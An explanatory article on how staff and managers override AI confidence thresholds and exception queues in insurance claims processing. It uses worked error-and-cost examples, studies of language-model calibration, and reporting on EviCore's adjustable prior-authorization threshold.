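# Staff overrides of AI confidence thresholds and exception queues in claims processing

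## What are confidence thresholds and exception queues, and who can override them?

Claims processing means deciding whether an insurer or benefit agency owes money on a request, and how much. Large payers now leave most of it to software, which settles routine claims and puts doubtful ones in an exception queue for staff. Many systems sort claims by a confidence score, which estimates how likely the software's output is to be correct or the request is to be approved. Claims that score above a set threshold go through without human review, while those below it wait in the queue.

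Staff and managers can change that split. An override is any staff act that sets aside what the system would otherwise do, whether for one claim (a case override) or many at once (a class-wide override). Some overrides protect people from software mistakes, but others lead to payments that aren't owed or refusals of valid claims.

### One claim from submission to appeal

When a hospital scans a patient's knee and bills a health insurer, the paperwork begins before the scan. CAQH (2025), a health-industry nonprofit, describes a sequence in which the hospital first checks the patient's coverage and, for some services, asks for prior authorization, the insurer's decision before treatment on whether it will pay. After the scan, the hospital submits its claim, with any supporting documents the insurer wants.

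Software then has to turn the submission into data. The claim form is the easy part because 98% of claims reach medical plans fully electronically, by CAQH's count. Only 24% of supporting documents arrive that way, and a program reading a scanned medical record can misread a date or find two figures for one charge. *How Confidence Scoring and Thresholds Keep Insurance AI in Check* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Roots, lists illegible pages and conflicting figures among the usual reasons for sending a case to a person.

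The claim next goes through rule checks, which flag it if it may have a problem. Agencies also call these flags edits, hold codes or stop payment alerts. Traditional Medicare, the US federal health programme for older and disabled people, runs edits on every claim before payment, according to GAO's *Medicare* (2026), a report from the audit office of the US Congress. Some edits deny claims with missing data, and others deny services that a provider should not bill together.

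Some insurers also use a model to score the claim. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators set common standards, has collected insurers' accounts of this step. In its *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, insurers describe using AI to recommend approvals, assess the risk on expensive claims and route claims to manual examiners. One insurer describes a prior authorization model that can only approve a request or pass it to ordinary human review.

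If the knee claim passes all these checks, the software pays it, which is called automatic adjudication. FICO's *How to Increase Claims Processing Automation* says this can handle 90% or more of a health plan's claims, but FICO sells decision software and gives no source for the figure. If the claim fails a check, it waits for a reviewer. A claims examiner can sort out a mismatched code, while a question of medical need goes to a clinician, who reads the patient's records. The reviewer pays the claim in full or in part, asks for more documents, or denies it. The hospital or the patient can appeal a denial. The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that are overturned, so it leaves out denials that nobody appealed.

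### Rules, learned scores and language models

A fixed rule applies the conditions its author wrote and gives the same answer to the same claim every time. It needs no confidence score because a claim either meets the conditions or doesn't. A learned model finds patterns in past claims and produces a confidence score. That score is useful only to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the cases scored at 90% should turn out as predicted.

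Language models, which produce text, are harder to score. Roots says developers can look at the probability the model gave each word it produced, ask the model to state its uncertainty in words, or ask the same question several times and see how much the answers vary. All three methods give estimates, and Roots warns that a model can appear certain about data it has misread.

The widely cited figure that 84% of health insurers use AI or machine learning "in some capacity" comes from a survey reported by NAIC (2025). Sixteen states ran the survey between November 2024 and January 2025, and 78 of the 93 companies that responded said they used the technology. The states picked companies with more than $250 million in premiums or a large share of a local market, so the results mostly exclude small insurers. The survey's definition includes generalized linear models, a standard statistical technique,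 but excludes scorecards that map a characteristic to a decision by fixed rule.

Fewer companies used AI for claims work. A third of those surveyed, 31 companies, had AI in production for claims adjudication, while 42 had it for fraud detection and 18 for prior authorization. The survey also asked what share of each company's AI, excluding generalized linear models, ran without human intervention. Of 84 companies, 54 answered none and another 21 answered 5%. Those answers don't measure how many claims software settles, because they exclude the rule-based systems that were paying claims long before AI.

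Comparisons with other kinds of insurance are unreliable. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) reports that 92% of health insurers, 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers used AI, planned to use it or were exploring it, but the car and home surveys excluded generalized linear models, while the health and life surveys included them. For claims on property and vehicles, a better guide is *Insurers using advanced analytics and AI report strong returns on investment* (2026), a survey of 59 insurers in the United States and Canada by the consultancy WTW. In that survey, 14% of insurers had claims processed from start to finish without a person, and 33% used advanced analytics to detect fraud. More than half used language models or other generative AI somewhere in the business.

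In claims work, language models have so far mostly helped the people who staff the queue. In August 2026 Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' finances, told state regulators that insurers use them to summarise claims for adjusters. Agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps on its own, remained mostly in early pilots, according to the meeting's minutes (NAIC, 2026). A few companies report going further. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* reported that Allianz Partners used AI agents to cut claims processing from days to minutes while people kept the decisions. SustainabilityHQ's *Aetna Reduces Claims Processing Time by More Than 20% With AI* attributes that figure to Aetna and applies it to complex claims that need manual review.

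Public evidence on learned confidence thresholds is thinner than that on rule-based flags. Government agencies put their flags in written instructions that auditors can read. Insurers' individual answers to the NAIC survey are confidential, and none of the 63 tables in the survey report is about thresholds. Much of the remaining evidence on thresholds comes from companies with a product to sell.

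### Five kinds of override

The table gives the usual arrangement; job titles and limits differ from one organisation to the next.

| Override | Who usually holds the power | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a threshold | An operations manager or the client insurer, often with a vendor making the change | A new setting, perhaps with a date and a reason; usually no mark on the claims themselves |
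| Waiving a flag | The agency or insurer that owns the rule; a supervisor, for a single claim | A written instruction or a changed rule |
| Bulk clearance | An operations manager or supervisor | Many closures with the same user, time and reason code |
| Overriding one case | A reviewer, or a supervisor above a money limit | A note or reason code in the claim's file |
| Signing off without examination | A reviewer | An ordinary decision under the reviewer's name |

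Moving a threshold changes how many claims staff see and which mistakes get past them, and the size of each effect depends on how the scores are distributed. Roots tells its customers that the choice is theirs and calls it "a risk-management decision, not a technical one". A carrier might let software handle most small policy changes and still send large commercial property claims to people. HealthEdge's *How Improving Auto Adjudication Rates Can Enhance Health Plan Performance* similarly says that the health plan owns the changes and the vendor guides it. Responsibility is less clear when an outside firm also runs the reviews, as EviCore does for health insurers. Imsirovic told the regulators that when a model's performance slips, an adjusted threshold is one sign that somebody is acting on the monitoring, so a change isn't suspicious in itself.

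In Medicare, a change to a flag can leave a detailed record. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, sends its contractors numbered instructions. One, on claims where another insurer pays first, lists which codes the system will process automatically and which it will suspend for manual review or deny. In another, CMS orders one code reactivated in the claims system and tells contractors to set others to suspend. Years later, an auditor can establish what changed and who was responsible for changing it. Record-keeping is harder when waivers are made in a hurry, as they were at California's unemployment agency during the pandemic.

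Bulk clearance means closing many flagged cases together without examining each one. Staff can clear a queue by paying every claim in it or denying every claim in it. Health plans did something related after a ransomware attack in February 2024 disabled Change Healthcare, a company that carries claims and payments between hospitals and insurers. CAQH reports that plans often worked through the resulting payment backlogs with bundled or advance payments, which let them send money before processing the claims in detail.

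An override of a single case is the easiest kind to see and defend. A reviewer pays a claim that the software flagged, or stops one that it would have paid, and records the reason. Roots recommends feeding these decisions back into the model to improve it. This helps if the reviewers are right, but the model will also learn any consistent errors they make.

Signing off without examination belongs in this list even though the reviewer may be agreeing with the software, because the system had set the case aside for a person to examine and nobody did. The file shows a human decision with a name and a date, just as it would after a careful reading. Press reports accused doctors at the insurer Cigna of signing off this way. One insurer in the NAIC survey mentions tools that monitor decision times to detect automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output when other available evidence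 contradicts it. A quick decision is only weak evidence of this bias, since some cases are easy. Imsirovic suggested asking instead whether the reviewer has enough information, time and authority to question the result.

### Wrongful payment and wrongful denial

A claims system can pay a claim it should have refused, or refuse one it should have paid. Payers track wrongful payments much better than wrongful refusals. In traditional Medicare, 6.55% of payments were improper in the 2025 fiscal year, according to MedPAC (2026), which advises Congress on the programme. The total was $28.83 billion, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare fee-for-service improper payments hit $28.8B*. CMS warns against reading the figure as a measure of fraud, because it also includes underpayments and payments with insufficient information.

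No equivalent figure exists for wrongful denials, and the available counts cover denials of every kind. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* reports that insurers on the public marketplaces for individual coverage denied about 85 million of 451 million in-network claims in 2024, or 19%. The Massachusetts Health Policy Commission found a rate of 20.4% among that state's insurers, who gave administrative reasons such as duplicate bills, incomplete claims and coding errors for a large share of the denials. Insurers are right to deny duplicate bills, so the rate of wrongful denials must be lower than the overall denial rate, but these figures don't show how much lower. A manager who watches only the improper payment rate will notice overrides that pay too much but miss those that deny too much.

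Whether the queue protects the claimant or the payer depends on what the software may decide alone. Many Medicare edits deny claims automatically. In a system like that, sending a doubtful claim to a person protects the claimant, because someone reviews it before it can be denied. In the two-outcome prior authorization model, the software can only approve a request or send it to the queue. Every denial comes from the queue, so the queue protects the payer, and a patient whose request goes there may be denied.

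UnitedHealth's finance chief, Wayne DeVeydt, said in July 2026 that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care, and Cigna and Aetna have made similar statements, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners, which handles billing for hospitals and so has a side in the dispute, told TechTarget that this is technically true, but that the technology determines "which cases enter the denial risk pathway". The NAIC survey is consistent with both accounts. Of 76 insurers selling individual health plans, 52 used, planned to use or were exploring AI to review prior authorization requests for approval, and only nine to review them for denial. State regulators partly share Sutter's view. They refused when the life insurers' trade association asked them to exempt algorithms that make no decisions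 on their own from a new examination tool, because such systems still influence the people who decide, according to earlier minutes from NAIC (2026).

Payment terms can bias a queue further. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, a Medicare trial that began in 2026, uses AI to test prior authorization for selected services. MedPAC notes that the companies conducting the model's medical reviews earn rewards for reducing unnecessary spending.

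An override that lets software settle more claims can help or harm claimants, depending on whether the software can deny claims. If it can only approve them, the override spares claimants a wait and perhaps a refusal. If it can also deny them, the override removes the human review that might have caught a mistake.

### Pressure to keep claims moving

Most reasons for overriding a queue are ordinary, starting with time limits. For prior authorization, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* gives limits of seven days for a standard request and 72 hours for an urgent one. Even careful review does harm if it is late, because a queued request may delay a patient's treatment and a queued claim delays a hospital's payment.

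Volume adds to the strain. CAQH estimates that medical administrative transactions in the United States rose 10% in a year, to 68.8 billion. Medicare alone pays more than a billion claims a year, and GAO reports that staff generally review fewer than 1% of claims by hand before payment. At that volume, reviewing one more claim in every hundred would mean about ten million more sets of medical records a year, each needing a trained clinician or coder to review it.

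The measured return on that labour can look poor. CMS estimates that from 2022 to 2024, manual reviews before payment stopped $27 million in potentially fraudulent Medicare payments, while automated denials stopped $132 million and revoking or deactivating providers' billing rights saved a projected $8 billion. These figures cover only suspected fraud, and GAO points out that many improper claims are found only when someone reads the medical record. A manager with a budget to meet may still conclude that manual review isn't worth its cost.

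There are few good public figures on what a review costs an insurer. CAQH's cost figures are for providers, who spent an average of between $7 and just over $8 on a manual transaction across its last three reports, and roughly $2.65 to $3.45 on an electronic one. Vendors market their products directly to insurers worried about the cost of review. HealthEdge reports that one client cut the share of authorization-related claims needing manual work by 56%, but that figure doesn't show whether a person had needed to handle those claims in the first place.

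Queues also grow when staff leave. In 2026, twelve states piloted an examination tool that regulators use to ask insurers whether a person is involved in AI systems that directly affect consumers, whether transaction volumes are high, and how the company finds and resolves exceptions. They also ask whether the company cut staff when it introduced the system. If it did, fewer reviewers are left to handle the cases the software sends them, and they can clear the queue in bulk much faster than the company can hire more reviewers.

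## How does moving a threshold change errors, workload and delay?

In this invented example, a payer's software decides whether to pay or deny 10,000 claims a day and scores how likely each decision is to be correct. Most of the claims are easy, and all 10,000 fall into three groups by score.

| Confidence score | Claims a day | Share the software gets right | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 7,000 | 99% | 70 |
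| 0.85 to 0.95 | 2,000 | 90% | 200 |
| Below 0.85 | 1,000 | 70% | 300 |

With the threshold at 0.95, the software settles 7,000 claims and sends 3,000 to staff. Nobody reviews the settled claims, which contain 70 errors. If a manager lowers the threshold to 0.85, the staff queue shrinks by two thirds, to 1,000 claims, but the number of unreviewed errors nearly quadruples, to 270.

Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch 80%, 100 of the 500 errors in the longer queue get through, bringing the day's total to 170. With the shorter queue, 60 of 300 get through, for a total of 330. So far the higher threshold looks much better.

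The higher threshold also gives staff three times as many claims to read. If the payer hires nobody, each claim gets a third of the time. Suppose reviewers then catch only 40% of the errors in the queue. They miss 300, and the 70 in unreviewed claims bring the total to 370, which is worse than the lower threshold with careful review. The rushed reviewers catch 80 errors in the middle group that would have gone unreviewed with the shorter queue, but they miss another 120 in the hardest group, where careful reading had helped most. The higher threshold leaves fewer errors overall only if reviewers catch more than 48% of those in the queue.

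Reviewers can also change correct decisions to wrong ones. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, includes these false corrections among the things a review process should measure. The longer queue holds 2,500 correct decisions and the shorter one 700, so false corrections do more harm in the longer queue. If careful reviewers wrongly changed 9% of the correct decisions they saw, the higher threshold would lose its whole advantage.

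### When a review is worth its cost

Counting errors treats a duplicate payment and a refused operation as equals. Putting a price on them gives a rule for single claims. Let p be the chance that the software is right, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a review and m the share of errors that the reviewer misses. Settling the claim automatically carries an expected loss of (1 − p)L. Sending it to a reviewer costs c and still leaves an expected loss of (1 − p)mL from errors the reviewer misses. Review is the cheaper choice when

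(1 − p)L > c + (1 − p)mL

or, after rearranging,

(1 − p)(1 − m)L > c.

The left side is the loss a review is expected to prevent. Solving for p gives the threshold, 1 − c / ((1 − m)L).

With a $15 review, a $600 loss and a reviewer who misses 20% of errors, the threshold is about 0.969. A review in the middle group prevents $48 of losses on average, while one in the top group prevents $4.80. If the reviewer misses 60% of errors, the threshold falls to about 0.938, because a less accurate review is worth $15 in fewer cases. A payer that lets its reviews deteriorate can therefore cite the results as a reason to review less.

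The rule treats the miss rate, m, as fixed, but in the example, adding 2,000 claims to the queue raised m for the other 1,000. Even at a 60% miss rate, reviewing a claim in the middle group prevents $24 of losses for $15, so the rule still sends those claims to staff, although the rushed queue produced more errors than the short one. A manager therefore has to compare the total cost of each queue. If the review budget stays at $15,000 a day, the short, careful queue costs $213,000 in reviews and errors, and the long, rushed one costs $237,000. Paying for careful review of all 3,000 claims lowers the total to $147,000, so the payer in this example should hire more reviewers.

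The threshold depends heavily on whose losses L includes. When a payer wrongly denies a $600 claim and the patient never appeals, the payer loses nothing. If L includes only the payer's average cost of $100 a denial for handling appeals and complaints, the threshold drops to about 0.81 and the whole middle group goes through unread, although the patients' losses are the same. Delay should be added to the cost of review, because every queued claim waits, including the 2,500 that the software had right. Adding $10 a claim for the harm of waiting lowers the first threshold from 0.969 to about 0.948.

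The score also has to measure the right thing. If it estimates the chance of approval, as with the 75% and 95% thresholds reported for EviCore, a low score marks a request that a reviewer may refuse. A payer could then start counting each refusal as money saved by review.

Default settings are suspect for the same reasons. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes a prototype that extracts data from insurance claims and, by default, filters out results scoring below 0.7. If a review costs $15 and reviewers are careful, that threshold suits errors that cost about $62 each.

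### A queue with more arrivals than reviewers

Suppose the payer's staff can carefully review 2,000 claims a day. At the 0.95 threshold, 3,000 arrive each day, so the backlog grows by 1,000 a day. After 14 days, 14,000 claims are waiting. Dividing that backlog by the daily capacity gives a wait of about seven days for a new claim, which is the time limit for a standard prior authorization request. If the manager then lowers the threshold to 0.85, only 1,000 claims arrive each day, and the backlog takes another 14 days to clear.

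Accepting the software's decisions on all 14,000 queued claims would clear the queue in an afternoon. One in six of those decisions is wrong, so this would release about 2,300 errors.

A threshold matched to staff capacity does better than either extreme. If a threshold of 0.90 splits the middle group in half, with 130 of its errors below the line and 70 above, the queue holds 2,000 claims containing 430 errors. Careful reviewers catch 344 of these, and 226 errors get through in total, including those above the threshold. A larger staff could reduce that total to 170, but at 0.90 the current staff can work through the queue without rushing or a growing backlog.

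Matching review capacity to the average workload isn't quite enough, because reviewers can't use idle time on a slow day to handle a later surge. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) make this point about fraud alerts in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, where they distinguish balancing analysts' work over a month from balancing it each day.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* sets strict rules for these choices. A designer should cap the share of documents sent to review at what the staff can handle, choose the threshold on one set of documents, and test it on another. If no threshold meets both the error limit and the cap, the system should not run unattended, and nobody should relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. These rules stop a designer from picking a setting that just happens to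 look good, but they don't help a manager who already has a backlog of 14,000 people.

### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

The cost rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, so that a designer could look for the lowest overall risk. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for rejecting doubtful cases. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a form of the rule in which the machine should reject a case when the expected loss from deciding is at least as large as the cost of rejecting. The rule for claims is the same, except that it accounts for an imperfect reviewer. If the reviewer never missed an error, the threshold would be 0.975.

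Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate. In the example, raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 sends 2,000 more claims to staff. If the scores are well calibrated, one in ten of those claims is wrong, so unreviewed errors fall by 200. The manager can work this out without reviewing any claims. If the scores are badly calibrated, the same calculation gives a precise but wrong answer.

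Under Chow's rule, a score only has to put a case on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether a case's true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A payer that has checked its scores around 0.95 therefore has good reason to trust a threshold there, but it has learned little about 0.85 and would need to check its scores around that value if it moved the threshold.

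A single threshold for all outputs may also be a poor choice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes different thresholds for different classes of output. A payer could apply this by requiring a higher score for the software to deny a claim than to pay one.

In selective classification, the designer sets a maximum error rate for the cases the software settles, then has it settle as many as possible within that limit. The share it settles is its coverage. In the example, a threshold of 0.95 gives 70% coverage with 1% errors, while 0.85 gives 90% coverage with 3% errors. This method doesn't require a price for each error, so it suits an organisation that can't agree on what a wrongful denial costs, although someone still has to decide whether to accept 1% or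 3% errors.

Neither method accounts for how good the reviewer is. Learning to defer does, by estimating whether a person would do better than the software on each case and handing over only those where they would. Some low-scoring claims then stay with the software because reviewers do even worse on them, and some high-scoring ones go to a specialist. Without a limit on workload, this approach would send the best analyst more cases than one person has time to review.

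Alves and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, built a version that keeps within those hours. A classifier estimates whether an application is fraudulent, a second model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly, and a solver then assigns a batch of cases at once without exceeding anyone's limit. They tested it on a million synthetic bank-account applications, generated from anonymised real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A separate model raised alerts, and the system divided them between the classifier and nine simulated analysts.

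Across six scenarios, the system cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In one typical scenario, errors cost 3.4 units per 100 alerts with the system, 3.63 with an earlier learning-to-defer method, 4.0 when alerts were assigned at random and 4.58 when the classifier handled them alone. In one of the six scenarios, the system beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 trials, too few to show a difference.

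These gains are modest, and the simulation that produced them leaves out the effect that reversed the result in the worked example. The simulated analysts' error rates depend on the case and on the alert model's score, but they don't rise with the number of alerts an analyst has already reviewed that day.

### Are language models' confidence scores calibrated?

Every calculation so far depends on a reliable p. The easiest way to get one from a language model is to ask for a confidence estimate, and researchers have compared these estimates with actual results on very different tasks.

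Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 with questions on general knowledge, logic and reading. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had newer models answer questions using folders of invented finance and insurance documents, a task closer to claims work. Two studies from November 2026 used much harder problems. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to name the person who wrote a text, and Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked for the chance of resolving open mathematical conjectures.

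| Study | Model and task | Average stated confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 11 older models, general questions | 88% | 79% |
| Sánchez | GPT-5.6 Sol, finance and insurance documents | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| Sánchez | Fable 5, same documents, only answers stated at 90% or more | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| *Frontier models need only one text* | Claude Opus 5.5, naming an author | 14.9% | 16.9% |
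| *Frontier models need only one text* | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, naming an author | 43% | 5% |
| Khaitan and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, open conjectures | 61.7% | 10.3% |

Overconfidence is common but not universal, and it varies widely between models doing the same task. The insurance-document results are the most relevant here but rest on the least data, 41 questions asked three times each. Sánchez re-examined the automatic marking and found that several conclusions depended on it.

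Difficulty explains part of the pattern. Michael and colleagues had models predict the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and a minimum age, and estimate the probability that the prediction was within a given number of years of the actual age. For a one-year margin, the models' stated probability was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%, while for a 20-year margin the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. If claims behave similarly, scores are most inflated on the hard cases that an exception queue is meant to catch.

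Stated confidence also clusters around certain values. The non-reasoning models in that study gave a multiple of five 91.4% of the time. When Sánchez supplied only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90% or above. A manager could therefore set the threshold anywhere from 50% to 90% without sending any answers to review, even though 17% were wrong. With scores like these, small changes to a threshold may have no effect until one releases thousands of claims at once.

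Newer models don't reliably fix this. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. Guessing at random and stating the true chance of being right would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test. A vendor that swaps models but leaves the threshold at 0.95 may change the error rate as much as if it had moved the threshold.

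A badly calibrated score can still be useful if it ranks doubtful cases below safe ones. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found that higher confidence generally went with higher accuracy, even though all eight models were overconfident on a test combining images and text, by 10.1 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by as much as 59.6 for others. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) simulated physician review of a model's classifications of patients' treatment histories. Choosing cases by how physicians had judged similar patients reached a 5% error rate with 46% less review than choosing at random, and 28% less than following the model's stated confidence. These figures imply that following stated confidence required about a quarter less review than choosing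 at random.

A confidence score can rank cases well without giving accurate probabilities. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) used GPT-4o to read fields from invoices, and the model got 26% of the fields wrong. A score combining image quality, page layout and the agreement of two separate readings picked out the errors far better than the model's stated confidence did. But the average gap between score and accuracy was initially slightly larger for the combined score (0.199) than for stated confidence (0.163). Adjusting the combined scores to match known outcomes cut the gap to 0.034, in a test of only 267 fields.

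*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, measured how many fields from invoices and order forms a system could accept without review while keeping errors among the accepted fields to 10%. Using the models' own confidence signals, the system could accept at most 7% of fields. This rose to 49% to 72% with a score that combined the legibility of the page, the usual position of each value, validity rules and a second model's reading. In one case, a model mistook the time of printing for the date of issue and reported 94% confidence, while the combined score for that value was 8%.

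A 10% error rate is too high for most payments, and at a 5% limit the combined score cleared only 28% of the fields on real invoices. A claim also has many fields, and if ten of them are each 95% likely to be right and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. For this reason, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* defines its score as the probability that the whole set of critical facts is correct.

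So a payer can't use a language model's stated confidence as p. It has to test and correct the scores using its own claims, and keep doing so as the claims change.

### When the mix of claims changes

Suppose a hospital group adopts a new billing format, and the software's accuracy in the top group falls from 99% to 96% while its confidence scores stay the same. Unreviewed errors rise from 70 to 280 a day, slightly more than when the manager lowered the threshold to 0.85, even though the settings haven't changed and the queue still holds 3,000 claims.

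A model's confidence score may fall much less than its accuracy when problems get harder. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a small model that had been trained to improve its calibration on two sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) constructs a theoretical case with unfamiliar inputs in which Chow's rule accepts everything that the best possible rule would reject.

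A change that lowers the scores is easier to notice because it lengthens the queue. If 1,000 claims a day drop from the top group to the bottom one, the queue grows to 4,000. Lowering the threshold to shrink the queue would be a mistake if those claims are in fact more doubtful.

### Claims that nobody reviews

Correcting the scores requires claims whose right answers are known, and there may be none above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, the payer learns about the 3,000 claims reviewed each day but little about the other 7,000. Choi and colleagues give a formula for what such partial checking can prove about accuracy. The example here assumes that reviewers' final answers are always right. They find 2,500 correct decisions in the queue, so the software's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 25% (if every unreviewed decision was wrong) to 95% (if every one was right). The true figure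 is 94.3%. Lowering the threshold to 0.85 widens the range to between 7% and 97%. A class-wide override that lets more claims through therefore also removes much of the evidence needed to judge it.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it occurs whenever a decision determines which outcomes people see. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives the example of child welfare, where agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the families they chose to investigate. Without further assumptions, such data can support only a range of possible answers, according to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026).

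The usual correction gives extra weight to reviewed cases that resemble the unreviewed ones, but it works only if every case had some chance of review. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is unreasonable when people choose the cases, because they may consistently pass over certain kinds. A fixed threshold makes the problem stricter, because a claim that scores above it, at 0.97 for example, has no chance of review. Random checks on settled claims give every claim some chance. In benchmark tests by Choi and colleagues, 200 checks, spread across confidence levels in proportion to the number of cases at each level, were typically enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within about 2.5 percentage points.

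Without such checks, the insurer is more likely to hear about the software's wrongful denials than its overpayments. A patient may appeal a denial, but a clinic that was paid twice has little reason to report it.

Even the queue's results can mislead, because they record only the errors reviewers notice. In the worked example, careful reviewers change 400 of the 3,000 queued decisions (13%), while rushed reviewers change 200 (7%) with the same software and claims. A manager who mistakes this drop for an improvement in the software will think there is a good case for lowering the threshold.

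## How have health insurers changed which requests get a full review?

The clearest public account of a moved threshold concerns EviCore, a company that insurers hire to decide prior authorization requests for scans, heart tests, cancer treatment and other expensive care. Cigna owns EviCore, which also works for Cigna's competitors and makes decisions for about 100 million people. In October 2024, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how EviCore sorted requests, based on internal documents, company data and dozens of interviews, most of them anonymous.

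### EviCore's threshold

EviCore's algorithm, which some insiders called "the dial", scores each request for its chance of approval. It can approve a request at once but can't deny one. Requests below the threshold go to nurses and doctors, who compare them with the company's medical guidelines, and only a doctor can issue a denial. Five former employees said that EviCore could adjust how many requests went to review. It could send only requests scoring below 75% to get fewer denials, or everything below 95% to get more.

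If an insurer receives 1,000 requests with scores between 75% and 95%, averaging 85%, its software will approve them all when the threshold is 75%. When the threshold is 95%, they all go to reviewers, who will refuse about 150 if the scores are well calibrated. Raising the threshold therefore leads to more denials even if the reviewers' standards stay the same.

Some of those 150 refusals may be right. Prior authorization is partly meant to stop unnecessary treatment, which can harm patients, and insurers point to studies that found 20% to 45% of some treatments wasteful or ineffective. But the score only predicts what a reviewer will decide, so it can be perfectly calibrated even when reviewers follow a bad guideline. In 2018 a CMS audit found that EviCore had contributed to "inappropriate denials" for 30 patients because it hadn't kept its cancer guidelines up to date. EviCore then retrained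 its staff.

EviCore had a financial reason to care about the number of denials. Some insurers paid it a flat rate for reviews, but under a risk contract EviCore took over responsibility for paying the claims. If an insurer had been spending $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore held the cost below that, EviCore kept the difference or split it with the insurer. A former executive said these contracts had far higher profit margins. EviCore also advertised that an insurer would pay out $3 less for every $1 it spent on the service.

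According to former employees, EviCore sometimes adjusted the algorithm without a client's knowledge when the savings looked too small to justify the contract. A former sales executive said insurers didn't explicitly demand denials but asked about "controlling the spend". Another former employee said Aetna and Cigna had requested "high touch" plans, which sent more cases to clinical review. Aetna didn't directly answer whether it used such plans, and Cigna didn't respond to the question.

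EviCore also adjusted its algorithm to approve more requests when insurers asked it to back off after doctors or employers complained about rejections. Patients whose requests were approved this way got faster answers, and the insurers presumably paid for some treatment that a reviewer would have refused. Neither reason for moving the threshold, low savings or complaints, involved checking whether the scores or the reviewers were accurate. Low savings don't prove that the software is approving too much. Doctors' complaints are somewhat better evidence of a problem because the doctors have examined the patients, but they also have an interest in getting paid.

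A higher threshold also takes up more of the reviewers' time. Gail Miller, a specialist in high-risk pregnancies who worked at EviCore for nine months from 2018, said her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour, or one every four minutes. Many of the requests were for treatments outside her specialty. At that pace, the 1,000 extra requests in the example would take one doctor about 67 hours. Four minutes may be enough for a request with a missing test result but is very little for a long cancer record. This is one doctor's account and doesn't show how other departments worked.

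EviCore replied through a Cigna spokesperson that it uses the latest medical evidence to ensure that patients get the care they need and avoid services they don't. It acknowledged using algorithms in some clinical programmes, but only to speed up approvals and reduce paperwork for doctors. It said it develops its guidelines with the help of peer-reviewed studies and professional societies, updates them routinely, and doesn't interpret them differently for different clients. It also said the teams that develop algorithms and negotiate contracts work separately from the reviewers to prevent conflicts of interest.

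The company also said that missing information is the most common reason for a denial, that doctors can appeal, and that it monitors appeal outcomes to improve its decisions. It said lower spending results naturally from better care and less waste, and benefits patients through lower bills and premiums. It said its clinical staff had high engagement, satisfaction and retention.

Most of this reply could be true even if the former employees are right. Keeping reviewers separate from the people who negotiate contracts protects the reviewers from pressure over individual cases. But when someone raises the threshold, reviewers get more requests and refuse more of them, even if they don't know about the change. In the replies ProPublica published, EviCore didn't confirm or deny moving the threshold to change the number of denials.

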